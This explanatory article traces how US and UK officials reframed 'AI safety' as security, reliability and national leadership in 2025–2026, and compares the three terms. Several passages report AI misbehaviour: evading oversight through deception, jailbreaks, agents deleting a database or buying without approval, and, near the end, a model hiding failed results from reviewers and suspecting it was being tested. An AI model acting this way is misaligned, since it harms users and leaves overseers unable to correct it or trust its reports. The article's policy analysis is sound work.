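# Rewording AI safety as security, reliability and American leadership since 2025

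## How "AI safety" lost favour in Washington

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, whether from accidents, misuse or the systems' own behaviour. In 2023 and 2024 governments used the term officially for a summit, new public institutes and their testing of the most advanced models. It fell from favour in Washington after Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Officials, advocacy groups and AI companies began to describe many of the same concerns as matters of security, reliability or American leadership. People still dispute how much of the work changed along with the wording.

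A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of such a model. For example, testers might ask it for help making a pathogen, or have it look for flaws in software, and record how far it gets. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them, whether or not anyone intended it. Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress so that an audience judges it in that light. For example, a sponsor could describe a test of whether a model can break into a power company's network as either consumer protection or national defence. The test would be the same, but the two descriptions attract different allies and may lead to different tests later.

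### What the label covered in 2023 and 2024

The phrase "AI safety" reached its widest audience when the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The governments there agreed a declaration on frontier AI that covered deliberate misuse and unintended failures of control. Twenty-eight nations, including the United States, promised to work together on "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible" AI, according to a New York Times report, *Vance in First Foreign Speech Tells Europe That U.S. Will Dominate A.I* (2025).

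Around the same time, Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute, a public body to evaluate frontier models and study how to make them safer. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. Neither institute could license a model or block its release, and both relied on companies for access. NIST also gathered about 200 industry partners in an AI Safety Institute Consortium. The National reported that NIST dropped the word "safety" from the consortium's name in 2026.

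Washington's fullest statement of the AI safety agenda was *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), an executive order that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. In *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, Harris and Jaikaran (2024) counted more than 100 tasks for over 50 federal bodies. The first of the order's eight principles was that AI "must be safe and secure". To that end, Biden called for evaluating systems before use and for attention to dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

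The most demanding provisions concerned "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples of such risks. A model could make it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It could enable powerful cyber attacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. The third example was loss of control, which Biden described as "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

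Companies developing such models had to give the government their training plans and describe how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs). They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, including any results on a model's ability to replicate itself. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Biden based these safety duties on the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct industry for national defence, so the strongest federal power used for AI safety was a national security power.

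The order also covered much more than catastrophes. Biden's other principles dealt with competition, workers, equity and civil rights, consumers, privacy, the government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad. His definition of red-teaming listed "harmful or discriminatory outputs" alongside "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", so a single official exercise could look for both racial bias and signs of a model escaping supervision. The later substitutes for "safety" all appeared in the order too. One section was titled "Ensuring Safe and Reliable AI", security came up throughout, and Biden wrote that the pace of AI "compels the United States to lead".

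### How the order became a party issue

AI safety at first had some support in both parties. Republicans "were once game" to make it part of the conversation on AI, Axios recalled in February 2025, and two Republican senators, Todd Young and Mike Rounds, had joined the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich in writing AI recommendations for the Senate. Republicans turned first against Biden's order. At a rally in late 2023, Trump promised to repeal it and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans, Defense One (2024) reported.

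The promise became party policy on 15 July 2024, when convention delegates adopted a new platform (Ballotpedia, *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*). In it, Republicans promised to repeal a "dangerous" order that they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In its place, they supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". GZERO Media pointed out that they did not explain what harm the order had done.

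Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had a more specific complaint. In the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, he called the platform an unsurprising backlash against a president who had tried to make AI law by decree. Defense One's list of what the order had produced by then helps identify the "leftwing ideas". It included guidance on government use of AI in areas such as benefits, and a rule applying nondiscrimination requirements to health programmes. Neither Thierer's comment nor the platform passage contains any objection to testing models for help with biological weapons. Such testing seems to have lost Republican support largely because it was associated with the rest of the agenda.

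Some safety advocates saw room to negotiate. Four days after the delegates voted, the Center for AI Policy asked in *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) what "human flourishing" might mean. It noted that Trump had not explained the phrase and suggested the Vatican and the Chicago School of Economics as possible sources. Democrats also used the language of national leadership. Kamala Harris told the Democratic convention she would make sure that "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century".

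Trump revoked Biden's AI order on the day he took office, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The AI order is 59th on its list of 78 revocations, between orders on COVID-19 vaccination requirements and West Bank sanctions. In the preamble, Trump blamed diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" for the state of the government, but gave no reason that concerned AI.

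*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the reasons three days later. Trump wrote that the country must develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" to keep its lead, and that its policy would be to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan and also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. The word "safety" does not appear in the text. However, Trump did not abolish or mention the AI Safety Institute, and he named national security as one of the purposes of dominance.

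People often conflate the two January orders. In a March 2025 letter to Congress, *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025), Trump correctly attributed the repeal to the order of 20 January. In December, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he credited the order of 23 January with ending "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". The later account makes the repeal look like a considered judgement on AI policy, but the text of the 20 January order does not support that reading.

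### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance presented the new position abroad on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit was the third in the series that began at Bletchley, and its French hosts had already left "safety" out of the title. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance says "safety" five times in about fifteen minutes and never defines it.

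Vance first mentioned safety as the title of "the conference a couple of years ago", and said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. Later he declared that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about ..." and said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. He used the word a third and fourth time to warn that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, leaders should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. The fifth use came at the close, when he conceded that his argument did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters".

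The suspicion of incumbents had some basis, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a licensing regime to the US Senate in 2023. By the time of the summit, the suspicion fitted Altman less well. He told Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate more", according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was in Paris, argued against the suspicion in *Emergency blog post*. He wrote that large companies are not the only ones who warn of serious near-term risks, and that their executives kept raising the alarm even though they had little incentive to do so under the Trump administration.

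Vance mainly criticised regulation, saying that too much of it "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The two laws he named were the European Union's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and its data protection regulation, the GDPR. Neither law is about testing frontier models. He did not mention biological weapons or systems that escape human control, which "AI safety" also covers.

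Vance's speech would have led listeners to connect AI safety with censorship. He agreed that the internet should be "a safe place", but said that protecting children from predators was different from preventing adults from seeing opinions "that the government thinks is misinformation". Directly after his warning about incumbents, he turned to "ahistorical social agendas" in AI, citing image generators that depicted George Washington as black. The association came from the order of his topics, since he never said that safety testing is censorship. Some coverage strengthened it. Deseret News (2025) reported that he called content moderation "authoritarian censorship", but in the transcript he uses that phrase when saying that American AI must not become a tool for such censorship.

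Vance kept other concerns from the old agenda but tied them to an adversary. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. His administration would protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse" and work with allies to keep dangerous capabilities out of hostile hands. In this passage, the danger depends on who holds the technology. He made the same point with a story about handling Lafayette's sword, a weapon "dangerous in the wrong hands" and a tool of liberty in the right ones. Because a sword does not act on its own, the comparison does not cover AI systems that do.

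Brundage was encouraged by the passage on theft. He wrote that security was in some respects "the new safety", because governments had neglected it, it needed years of preparation, and it should appeal to both parties. By ruling out the risks that Vance had played down, he also inferred that Vance might accept light rules aimed at only the most extreme risks. That reading is generous, since Vance endorsed no such rule, and Brundage half admitted this by calling it reading between the lines. Conservative commentators took a simpler message from the speech. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quoted the closing concession but summed up the message to Europe as a call to drop a "regressive overemphasis on AI safety". R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* left out the concession and praised the speech as a break with Biden's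 "fear-based" approach.

### The days after the speech

More than 60 nations, including China, backed the summit's declaration, but the United States did not. Deseret News, citing Reuters, reported that Vance had refused to sign; he did not mention the declaration in his speech. The United States may have objected to the text, which promised "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the same words as in the title of Biden's executive order. It also covered gender equality, linguistic diversity and sustainability, themes close to those Trump had removed from federal policy three weeks earlier. Britain did not sign either, but its government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security. Within days, British ministers had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of their own institute.

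Press reports are the main source for what happened to the American institute in those weeks. Axios reported that its staff had not been invited to Paris and, the following week, that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissal of probationary employees, who were new to their posts and had little job protection. The administration had not announced the cuts, and Axios described them as something that might not happen. Axios could not tell whether officials objected to the institute's work or simply found its staff easy to dismiss, since the institute was new and most of them were on probation.

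Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, had said earlier that month that he would reintroduce a bill to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Lawmakers from both parties had previously supported renaming it, which suggests that even some of its supporters considered the word "safety" a liability. The institute's defenders now argued in the administration's terms. A former Commerce Department official told Axios that the government would lose its view into the most powerful models by being "allergic" to the word safety, and called this self-defeating for an administration "trying to maintain national dominance". Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that losing so many technical staff would "gravely undermine our ability to ensure America leads in AI".

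## What safety, security and reliability each mean

Engineers distinguished safety, security and reliability long before politicians began swapping the words, and a system can have one of these properties without the others. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that is safe in normal conditions but could be taken over remotely by a hacker.

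People who work on AI agree less about what the words mean. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes both "AI security" and "AI safety" as "inconsistently defined" among researchers, policymakers and practitioners. Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security.

### Safety

The broadest engineering definition of safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft standards. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, which means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on society's current values. A safe ladder can therefore still injure someone, as long as society accepts the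 remaining risk of a fall.

This definition does not depend on what causes the harm. The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, specifies where the harm falls, referring to risk "to the outside" of the system. The guide also tells standards writers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that results from predictable human behaviour. Its examples of users are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, not criminals. But criminal use of a widely available chatbot is easy to predict, so the engineering tradition gives no reason to limit safety to faults in the product.

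The best-known definition for AI is similarly broad. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that the British government commissioned, calls a system safe if it is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Lin and colleagues object to this breadth and define safety as avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes. They assign deliberate attacks to security because the two problems need different tools.

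What a renaming changes depends on how safety is defined. If the definition is broad, security is largely a part of safety, and a body that moves from "safety" to "security" has announced a narrower subject. If it is narrow, safety and security are neighbouring fields, and the body has announced a different subject. Governments used the broad definition in 2023 and 2024, so their later changes should be judged by it.

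### Security

Lin and colleagues call an AI system secure if it stays "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". In their account, a security problem requires an asset worth protecting (such as a model's weights or training data), an adversary who wants to steal, corrupt or disable it, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. A dangerous fault that involves no adversary is not a security problem.

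NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework that the agency is now revising, describes a secure system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability. This means that outsiders cannot read or change anything without permission, or stop the system from working for its rightful users. NIST's examples of security concerns include attackers poisoning training data or copying a model.

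Lin and colleagues use the example of a message to show why an adversary changes the engineering. Suppose Alice sends Bob some text over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which Bob can recalculate to check whether noise has altered the text. The checksum gives no protection against Eve, who rewrites the text and calculates a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key.

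Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that a failure that happens by accident once in a million uses may happen every time if an attacker knows how to trigger it. Safety engineers can therefore often work with failure rates, while security engineers look for the worst case.

Governments also use "security" in a wider sense that includes protecting a country from attackers who use AI, whereas the technical definitions cover protecting the AI system itself from attackers. Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, said that his renamed institute would protect citizens from "those who would look to use AI against our institutions" (Jennings-Trace, *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*).

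Only one of the two senses of "AI security" covers a criminal who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and finds that it has no safeguards. The technical definition does not apply, because the criminal has attacked no AI system and stolen nothing. For Kyle's institute, however, this is a central case. A government that says it now works on "AI security" could therefore mean either sense.

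### Reliability

NIST uses an international standard's definition of reliability, the "ability of an item to perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. Because the definition depends on what is required, somebody has to decide what the system should do before anyone can measure how often it does it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification ("did I build the system right?"), from validation, which checks whether it serves users and society ("did I build the right system?"). A reliability figure mostly measures whether a system meets its specification, so if the specification is bad, a high figure means that the system consistently does the wrong thing.

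Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, try to close this gap by requiring a fuller specification. They consider a reliability claim meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Their definition of failure includes wrong answers, unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. It therefore covers both an airline chatbot misstating a fare and an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps and little supervision) breaking out of a test environment. Reliability can then cover much of what people call safety, but only the failures that the specification includes.

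*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed measurements. The researchers tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that models released over 24 months had become much better at completing tasks but only slightly more reliable. One of their measures is consistency across repeated attempts at the same task. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts scores zero, while an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores one, because its users know what to expect.

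Rabanser and colleagues studied reliability under natural variation and ordinary faults, such as a reworded request or a tool that times out. They excluded deliberate attacks, which is sensible for a study of reliability. However, a system that is reliable in this sense may still fail against hostile users.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes worries about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents, so a company that fixes these problems can sell more of its product. It has less incentive to prevent harm to people other than its customers.

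### Six cases

The table applies the three words to six kinds of failure. It uses the broad sense of safety and counts either sense of security.

| Case | Safety | Security | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbroken model helps someone make a weapon | Yes: people outside the system may die | Yes: an adversary has beaten a safeguard and plans to attack others | Only if the specification required the safeguard to withstand attack |
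| A thief copies a model's weights | Indirectly: harm follows only if someone misuses the copy | Yes: an adversary has taken an asset | No: the original works as before |
| An agent leaves its assigned task unprompted | Yes: it may damage things its operator never meant it to touch | No: there is no attacker | Yes: it did not do what its operator specified |
| A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | Yes: it endangers the user's life | No: the user is not attacking anything | Only if the specification ruled such replies out |
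| A hiring tool is biased | Disputed: it depends on what counts as harm | No: nobody has attacked the tool or used it as a weapon | Only if the specification required fair treatment |
| A model dependably carries out a harmful instruction | Yes: harm results | Only if the person giving the instruction is hostile | No: it performs as specified |

"Safety" covers four of the six cases outright, "security" two and "reliability" one.

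Jailbreaking means writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Security and safety specialists can disagree about how much a particular jailbreak matters. In the standard demonstration, a model explains how to build a bomb, and Qi and colleagues describe critics who dismiss this because the instructions are too naive to be useful. That is a fair point about safety, since little harm follows. A security researcher would still count the jailbreak as a failure, because an attacker broke a guardrail that was supposed to hold. Qi and colleagues favour studying such failures early, before the models become more dangerous.

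Agents have already strayed from their tasks without an attacker's involvement. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's approval. Calling such an agent a security threat means treating the agent itself as the adversary, which stretches a word that otherwise refers to people with hostile aims.

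A security remit would most easily leave out self-harm, because no adversary is involved. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that chatbots have played a part in suicides, sometimes by "confirming and actively supporting" a vulnerable person's harmful beliefs and plans. A chatbot that does this may even be meeting its specification, if its developer trained it to be agreeable and did not consider what agreement would mean for a user in crisis.

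Definitions of safety differ on whether it includes bias in the hiring tool. ISO/IEC's definition of harm covers health, property and the environment, and being unfairly denied a job doesn't fit easily under any of these. NIST treats harmful bias as separate from safety, while Lin and colleagues include it. Bias doesn't fit naturally under "security" or "reliability", and a tool that has learned from prejudiced hiring decisions can reproduce them very consistently. This helps explain why the loss of work on bias later became a separate complaint.

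A model can be reliable without being safe, most clearly when it obeys a harmful instruction. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to shut off the heating in January in every flat where the rent is late, and the agent does so promptly every time. It would get full marks on a test of performance to specification, yet making it more reliable would make the outcome worse.

### An agent that stays on task 99.9% of the time

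If an agent stays within its assigned task 99.9% of the time, it leaves the task about 10 times in 10,000 attempts. An engineer could report that rate as the agent's reliability, but someone responsible for safety would also need to know what the agent did on those 10 occasions.

Two agents can share this reliability rate even if their departures differ in severity. The first agent's 10 departures might all be minor, such as opening a file it did not need, while the second agent might have nine minor departures and one in which it deletes a customer database.

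Rabanser and colleagues account for severity by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from one. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a serious one 1. The first agent therefore scores 1 − (0.001 × 0.25), or 0.99975. The deleted database raises the second agent's average severity to 0.325, so it scores 0.999675, which is less than 0.0001 below the first.

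Even an average that includes severity can therefore hide a disaster. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would obscure an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. They treat safety as a separate limit, so good results elsewhere cannot offset a decline in it. Aviation regulators take a similar approach. The paper cites an American target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which applies regardless of how well the average flight goes.

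Rare failures are also hard to find. If the second agent deletes a database once in 10,000 tasks, and each task is independent, a tester who runs 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. The company may then deploy the agent on ten million tasks a month and face about 1,000 deletions. An incident report, such as a news story about one deleted database, proves that the failure can happen, but nobody can calculate a rate without knowing how many tasks went well, and Pan and colleagues complain that companies rarely record this number.

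The 99.9% figure describes ordinary use and is almost useless when someone is attacking the agent. If a particular sentence in an email sends the agent off its task, an attacker who knows the sentence can send it 10,000 times, and the agent will go off task every time. A security tester therefore needs to know whether such a sentence exists.

Departures from a task also differ in how hard they are to stop. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes three grades. A "deviation" does little damage and is easy to interrupt, "bounded" loss of control does serious damage but people can still interrupt it, and "strict" loss of control does serious damage and is hard to interrupt. All of the first agent's departures would be deviations. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined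 to date", with a range from a chatbot slipping past a guardrail to a catastrophe. An official definition of a control incident must therefore specify where on that range incidents begin.

### Whether "security" can stand in for "safety"

The six cases suggest that something goes missing when "security" replaces "safety". The argument that nothing important does can be set out in four premises:

1. The gravest harms from AI will come from people who use it to attack others.
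2. Guarding against those people takes the same tests and expertise as other safety work.
3. Faults that arise without an attacker will get attention anyway, because attackers could exploit them.
4. The name of a public body does not decide what its staff work on.

If all four are true, a government can drop the word at no cost and gain the support of politicians who distrust it.

The evidence that deliberate attacks deserve priority is fairly strong. The Singapore AI Safety Institute reports that misuse is growing steeply, especially cyber attacks and sexual imagery made without consent, and that several developers can no longer rule out a high risk that their models would help with biological weapons. But it also describes AI behaviour that undermines human control as "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into misuse,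 malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Of these, only misuse requires a perpetrator, and nobody can yet show that it will always cause the worst harm.

Much of the testing for safety and security overlaps. Measuring a model's hacking ability takes much the same work whether the worry is a foreign hacker or the model acting alone. But a body that looks only for attackers would have little reason to run real-world trials of how chatbots affect mental health, which the Singapore AI Safety Institute recommends doing with a gradual rollout, as in medicine. A security tester can also undervalue training a model to behave well, which Qi and colleagues note reduces accidental harm even when a determined attacker can get around it.

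The third premise, that attackers exploit ordinary faults, is true. Lin and colleagues mention that a predictable bias could help someone spread targeted disinformation, and that an overly trusting model is easier to manipulate. A security body therefore has a reason to study some faults, but not those that hurt people and are of no use to an attacker. The chatbot that encourages self-harm may be an example. Ranking faults by their use to attackers also sets the wrong priorities, because a fault that would be devastating by accident might interest attackers very little.

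Kyle said that the British institute's work "won't change" under its new name. One piece of evidence for this comes from IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, which reported that the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sits inside the AI Security Institute. That report still covers malfunctions. But names can influence what people think they have agreed to. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and assume that security is included, while legislators who separate the two words write rules that leave security out. The term "AI security" could cause the opposite misunderstanding, and the rules would then leave out faulty systems.

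### The Center for AI Policy's conditional acceptance

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, responded to Britain's name change within days in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). The group wrote that a name change "can be just that" and gave two reasons for this one. Politicians increasingly saw AI as a form of national power, and some people thought "safety" had expanded to include emotional harm, which the group called a highly partisan issue. If American policymakers wanted to copy the new name, the group said "That's fine", since arguing about names would waste time.

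It accepted this on the condition that the American institute, whatever its name, keep working on both misuse and the technical risks in AI systems themselves. The group feared that the British institute would now deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It compared this to ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. Its main concern was that people would hand more decisions to AI in power grids, water systems, financial markets and war, where a malfunction could be devastating even if nobody attacked.

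The comparison is a good one, because a plane with a cracked wing will crash even with a loyal pilot. It fits jailbreaks less well, because the harm there requires both a weakness in the machine and a hostile person. The fear was also based on how ministers had described the institute's focus in its first week, which is weak evidence of what its staff would go on to do. The essay is still a persuasive reply to the four premises, because it accepts that a name need not decide the work and asks instead for a commitment about the work.

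Other critics doubt that the old term, "safety", was much worth keeping. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, accuse AI companies and "AI safety" organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that they replaced the established methods and terms of safety engineering with vague alternatives. They argue that this made it easier to rush AI into military use with lower standards. If they are right, "AI safety" had already lost much of its engineering content before any government dropped it. They want AI systems to meet risk thresholds before the armed forces can use them, which neither the old term nor the new one guarantees.

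ISO/IEC's guide advises writers to avoid "safety" as a descriptive label where they can, because the public may take it as a promise that nothing will go wrong. It recommends naming the objective instead, so a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". This advice doesn't support replacing "safety" with "security" or "reliability" in the name of an AI safety institute, because each word describes only some of what the institutes were set up to do.

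### Five checks for a renaming

A renaming amounts to dilution if the body afterwards has a narrower remit, weaker powers, fewer resources, less access or less published work than before. Even a clear decline would not prove that the new name caused it, since a government may cut a budget for unrelated reasons.

1. Which subjects does the body cover? Its written remit should show whether it still deals with failures that have no attacker, such as the agent that leaves its task or the chatbot that encourages self-harm. The remit may also have grown, in which case the new name has come with more work.
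2. What can it compel companies to do? A law might let it demand information, require a test or stop a release. The original British and American institutes could not block a model, so a new name could not take that power from them. The reporting duties in Biden's order are a separate question from what happened to the institute.
3. How much money and how many staff does it have? The number of technical specialists matters more than the total headcount. If the body takes on new subjects with the same team, each subject gets less attention even though nobody has announced a cut.
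4. What access does it have to models? Testers learn more if they see a model before its release, have enough time and can switch off its safeguards to find out what it is capable of. Where access depends on a company's goodwill, the company can withdraw it without any change in the law.
5. What does it publish? Methods and results let outsiders judge whether a subject in the remit gets any real work. A security body has good reasons to keep some findings secret, such as a working recipe for a pathogen, so a drop in publications may reflect more sensitive work rather than less of it. Those reasons are much weaker for a study of how often agents leave their tasks, or of how chatbots respond to people in distress.

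## Britain's AI Security Institute and the names other governments chose

Britain was the first country to remove "safety" from its institute's name. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The AI Safety Institute, a research body inside Kyle's department, became the AI Security Institute.

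### What Kyle announced

In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the new name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". Most of his examples involved attackers. He said state-sponsored hackers were using AI to write malicious code, and fraudsters had stolen $25 million by impersonating bank officials with live deepfakes on a video call. He also said the institute had found that models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time in 2024, and that the safeguards of every model it tested could be evaded.

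The institute gained some new work. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release for the announcement, introduced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office on crimes such as using AI to make child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess whether frontier models could help with weapons research. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

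The government also excluded bias and free speech from the institute's work, though its wording varied. According to the press release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In Munich, Kyle said that its scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In a letter on 24 February to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department were dealing with those matters. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias, and the department's work on AI assurance. In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) used the mildest wording, saying that the team's work "doesn't centre on" either subject.

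None of these versions forbids the institute to test a model for bias, but they give its staff little reason to start. In Paris, Vance had connected AI safety with the same two subjects, censorship and "social agendas". Kyle did not mention him, and no British document cites American pressure as a reason for the change. Still, publicly giving up both subjects would make the institute easier to defend in Washington.

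In the written statement, Kyle also said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security from the start. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, disagrees because the institute pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. On that evidence, the government took a subject away from the institute as well as giving it new ones. The trade news service MLex emphasised the additions in *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) and described the role as "broadened".

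In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic". He made the point more mildly in his letter to Onwurah, citing a warning in the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves". All the risks listed in the press release, however, require a perpetrator, so people who read nothing else could have concluded, as the Center for AI Policy feared, that the institute had given up work on loss of control as well.

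### Whether the work changed

Kyle promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Of the five checks for dilution, only the one on remit found a loss, which concerns bias. The institute has more money and publishes more than before, while its powers and its dependence on companies for access are much the same.

The best evidence that loss of control stayed in the institute's remit is a letter its directors sent in late November 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They briefed Burnham on the growing risks as companies use AI to build their next models. They wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better systems without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human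 control, calls for global action*. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

The technology site Paktechstan published longer extracts from the letter. According to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the directors told Burnham there was no known way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The article also reported the institute's findings on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The model hid failed results from reviewers and missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, or 51% when it could also read a chain of thought (a model's written reasoning). In 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. All of these are problems with the model itself and can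 occur without an attacker.

In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that pays other researchers to work on making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute itself has run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, which it published in *Science* and features on its home page. This research can help a government counter propaganda, but a chatbot can also mislead its users without anyone directing it to.

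Kyle said that his department would deal with bias elsewhere. He named two programmes, which he described as supporting solutions to discrimination and helping the economy adopt AI responsibly. Neither description includes testing frontier models. To find out whether a new model treats job applicants unfairly, the government would therefore have to use someone other than its main team of model testers, or persuade that team to do work its minister had said it would not focus on.

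The institute still cannot block a model's release. Kyle told an audience in Munich that testing was "not a barrier to market access". By December 2026 the government had decided to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing its own AI legislation, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

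A bill then before Parliament would require operators of essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious cyber attacks within 24 hours. It would mainly protect those services, and would not oblige AI developers to submit their models for testing. Burnham could only ask the companies to be transparent. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, thought this was too weak. He said in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that AI companies were unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

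In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute, according to *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an Agence France-Presse report in The Straits Times. The new name probably had little to do with the increase, which came 20 months after the renaming and followed security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

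Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about $10 million a year, one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies about $80 million for Britain. Burnham's office cited another £500 million from the Budget, but that sum covers cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing.

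The Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to "rogue agentic incidents", according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit's name stretches "security" to cover agents that go rogue without an attacker.

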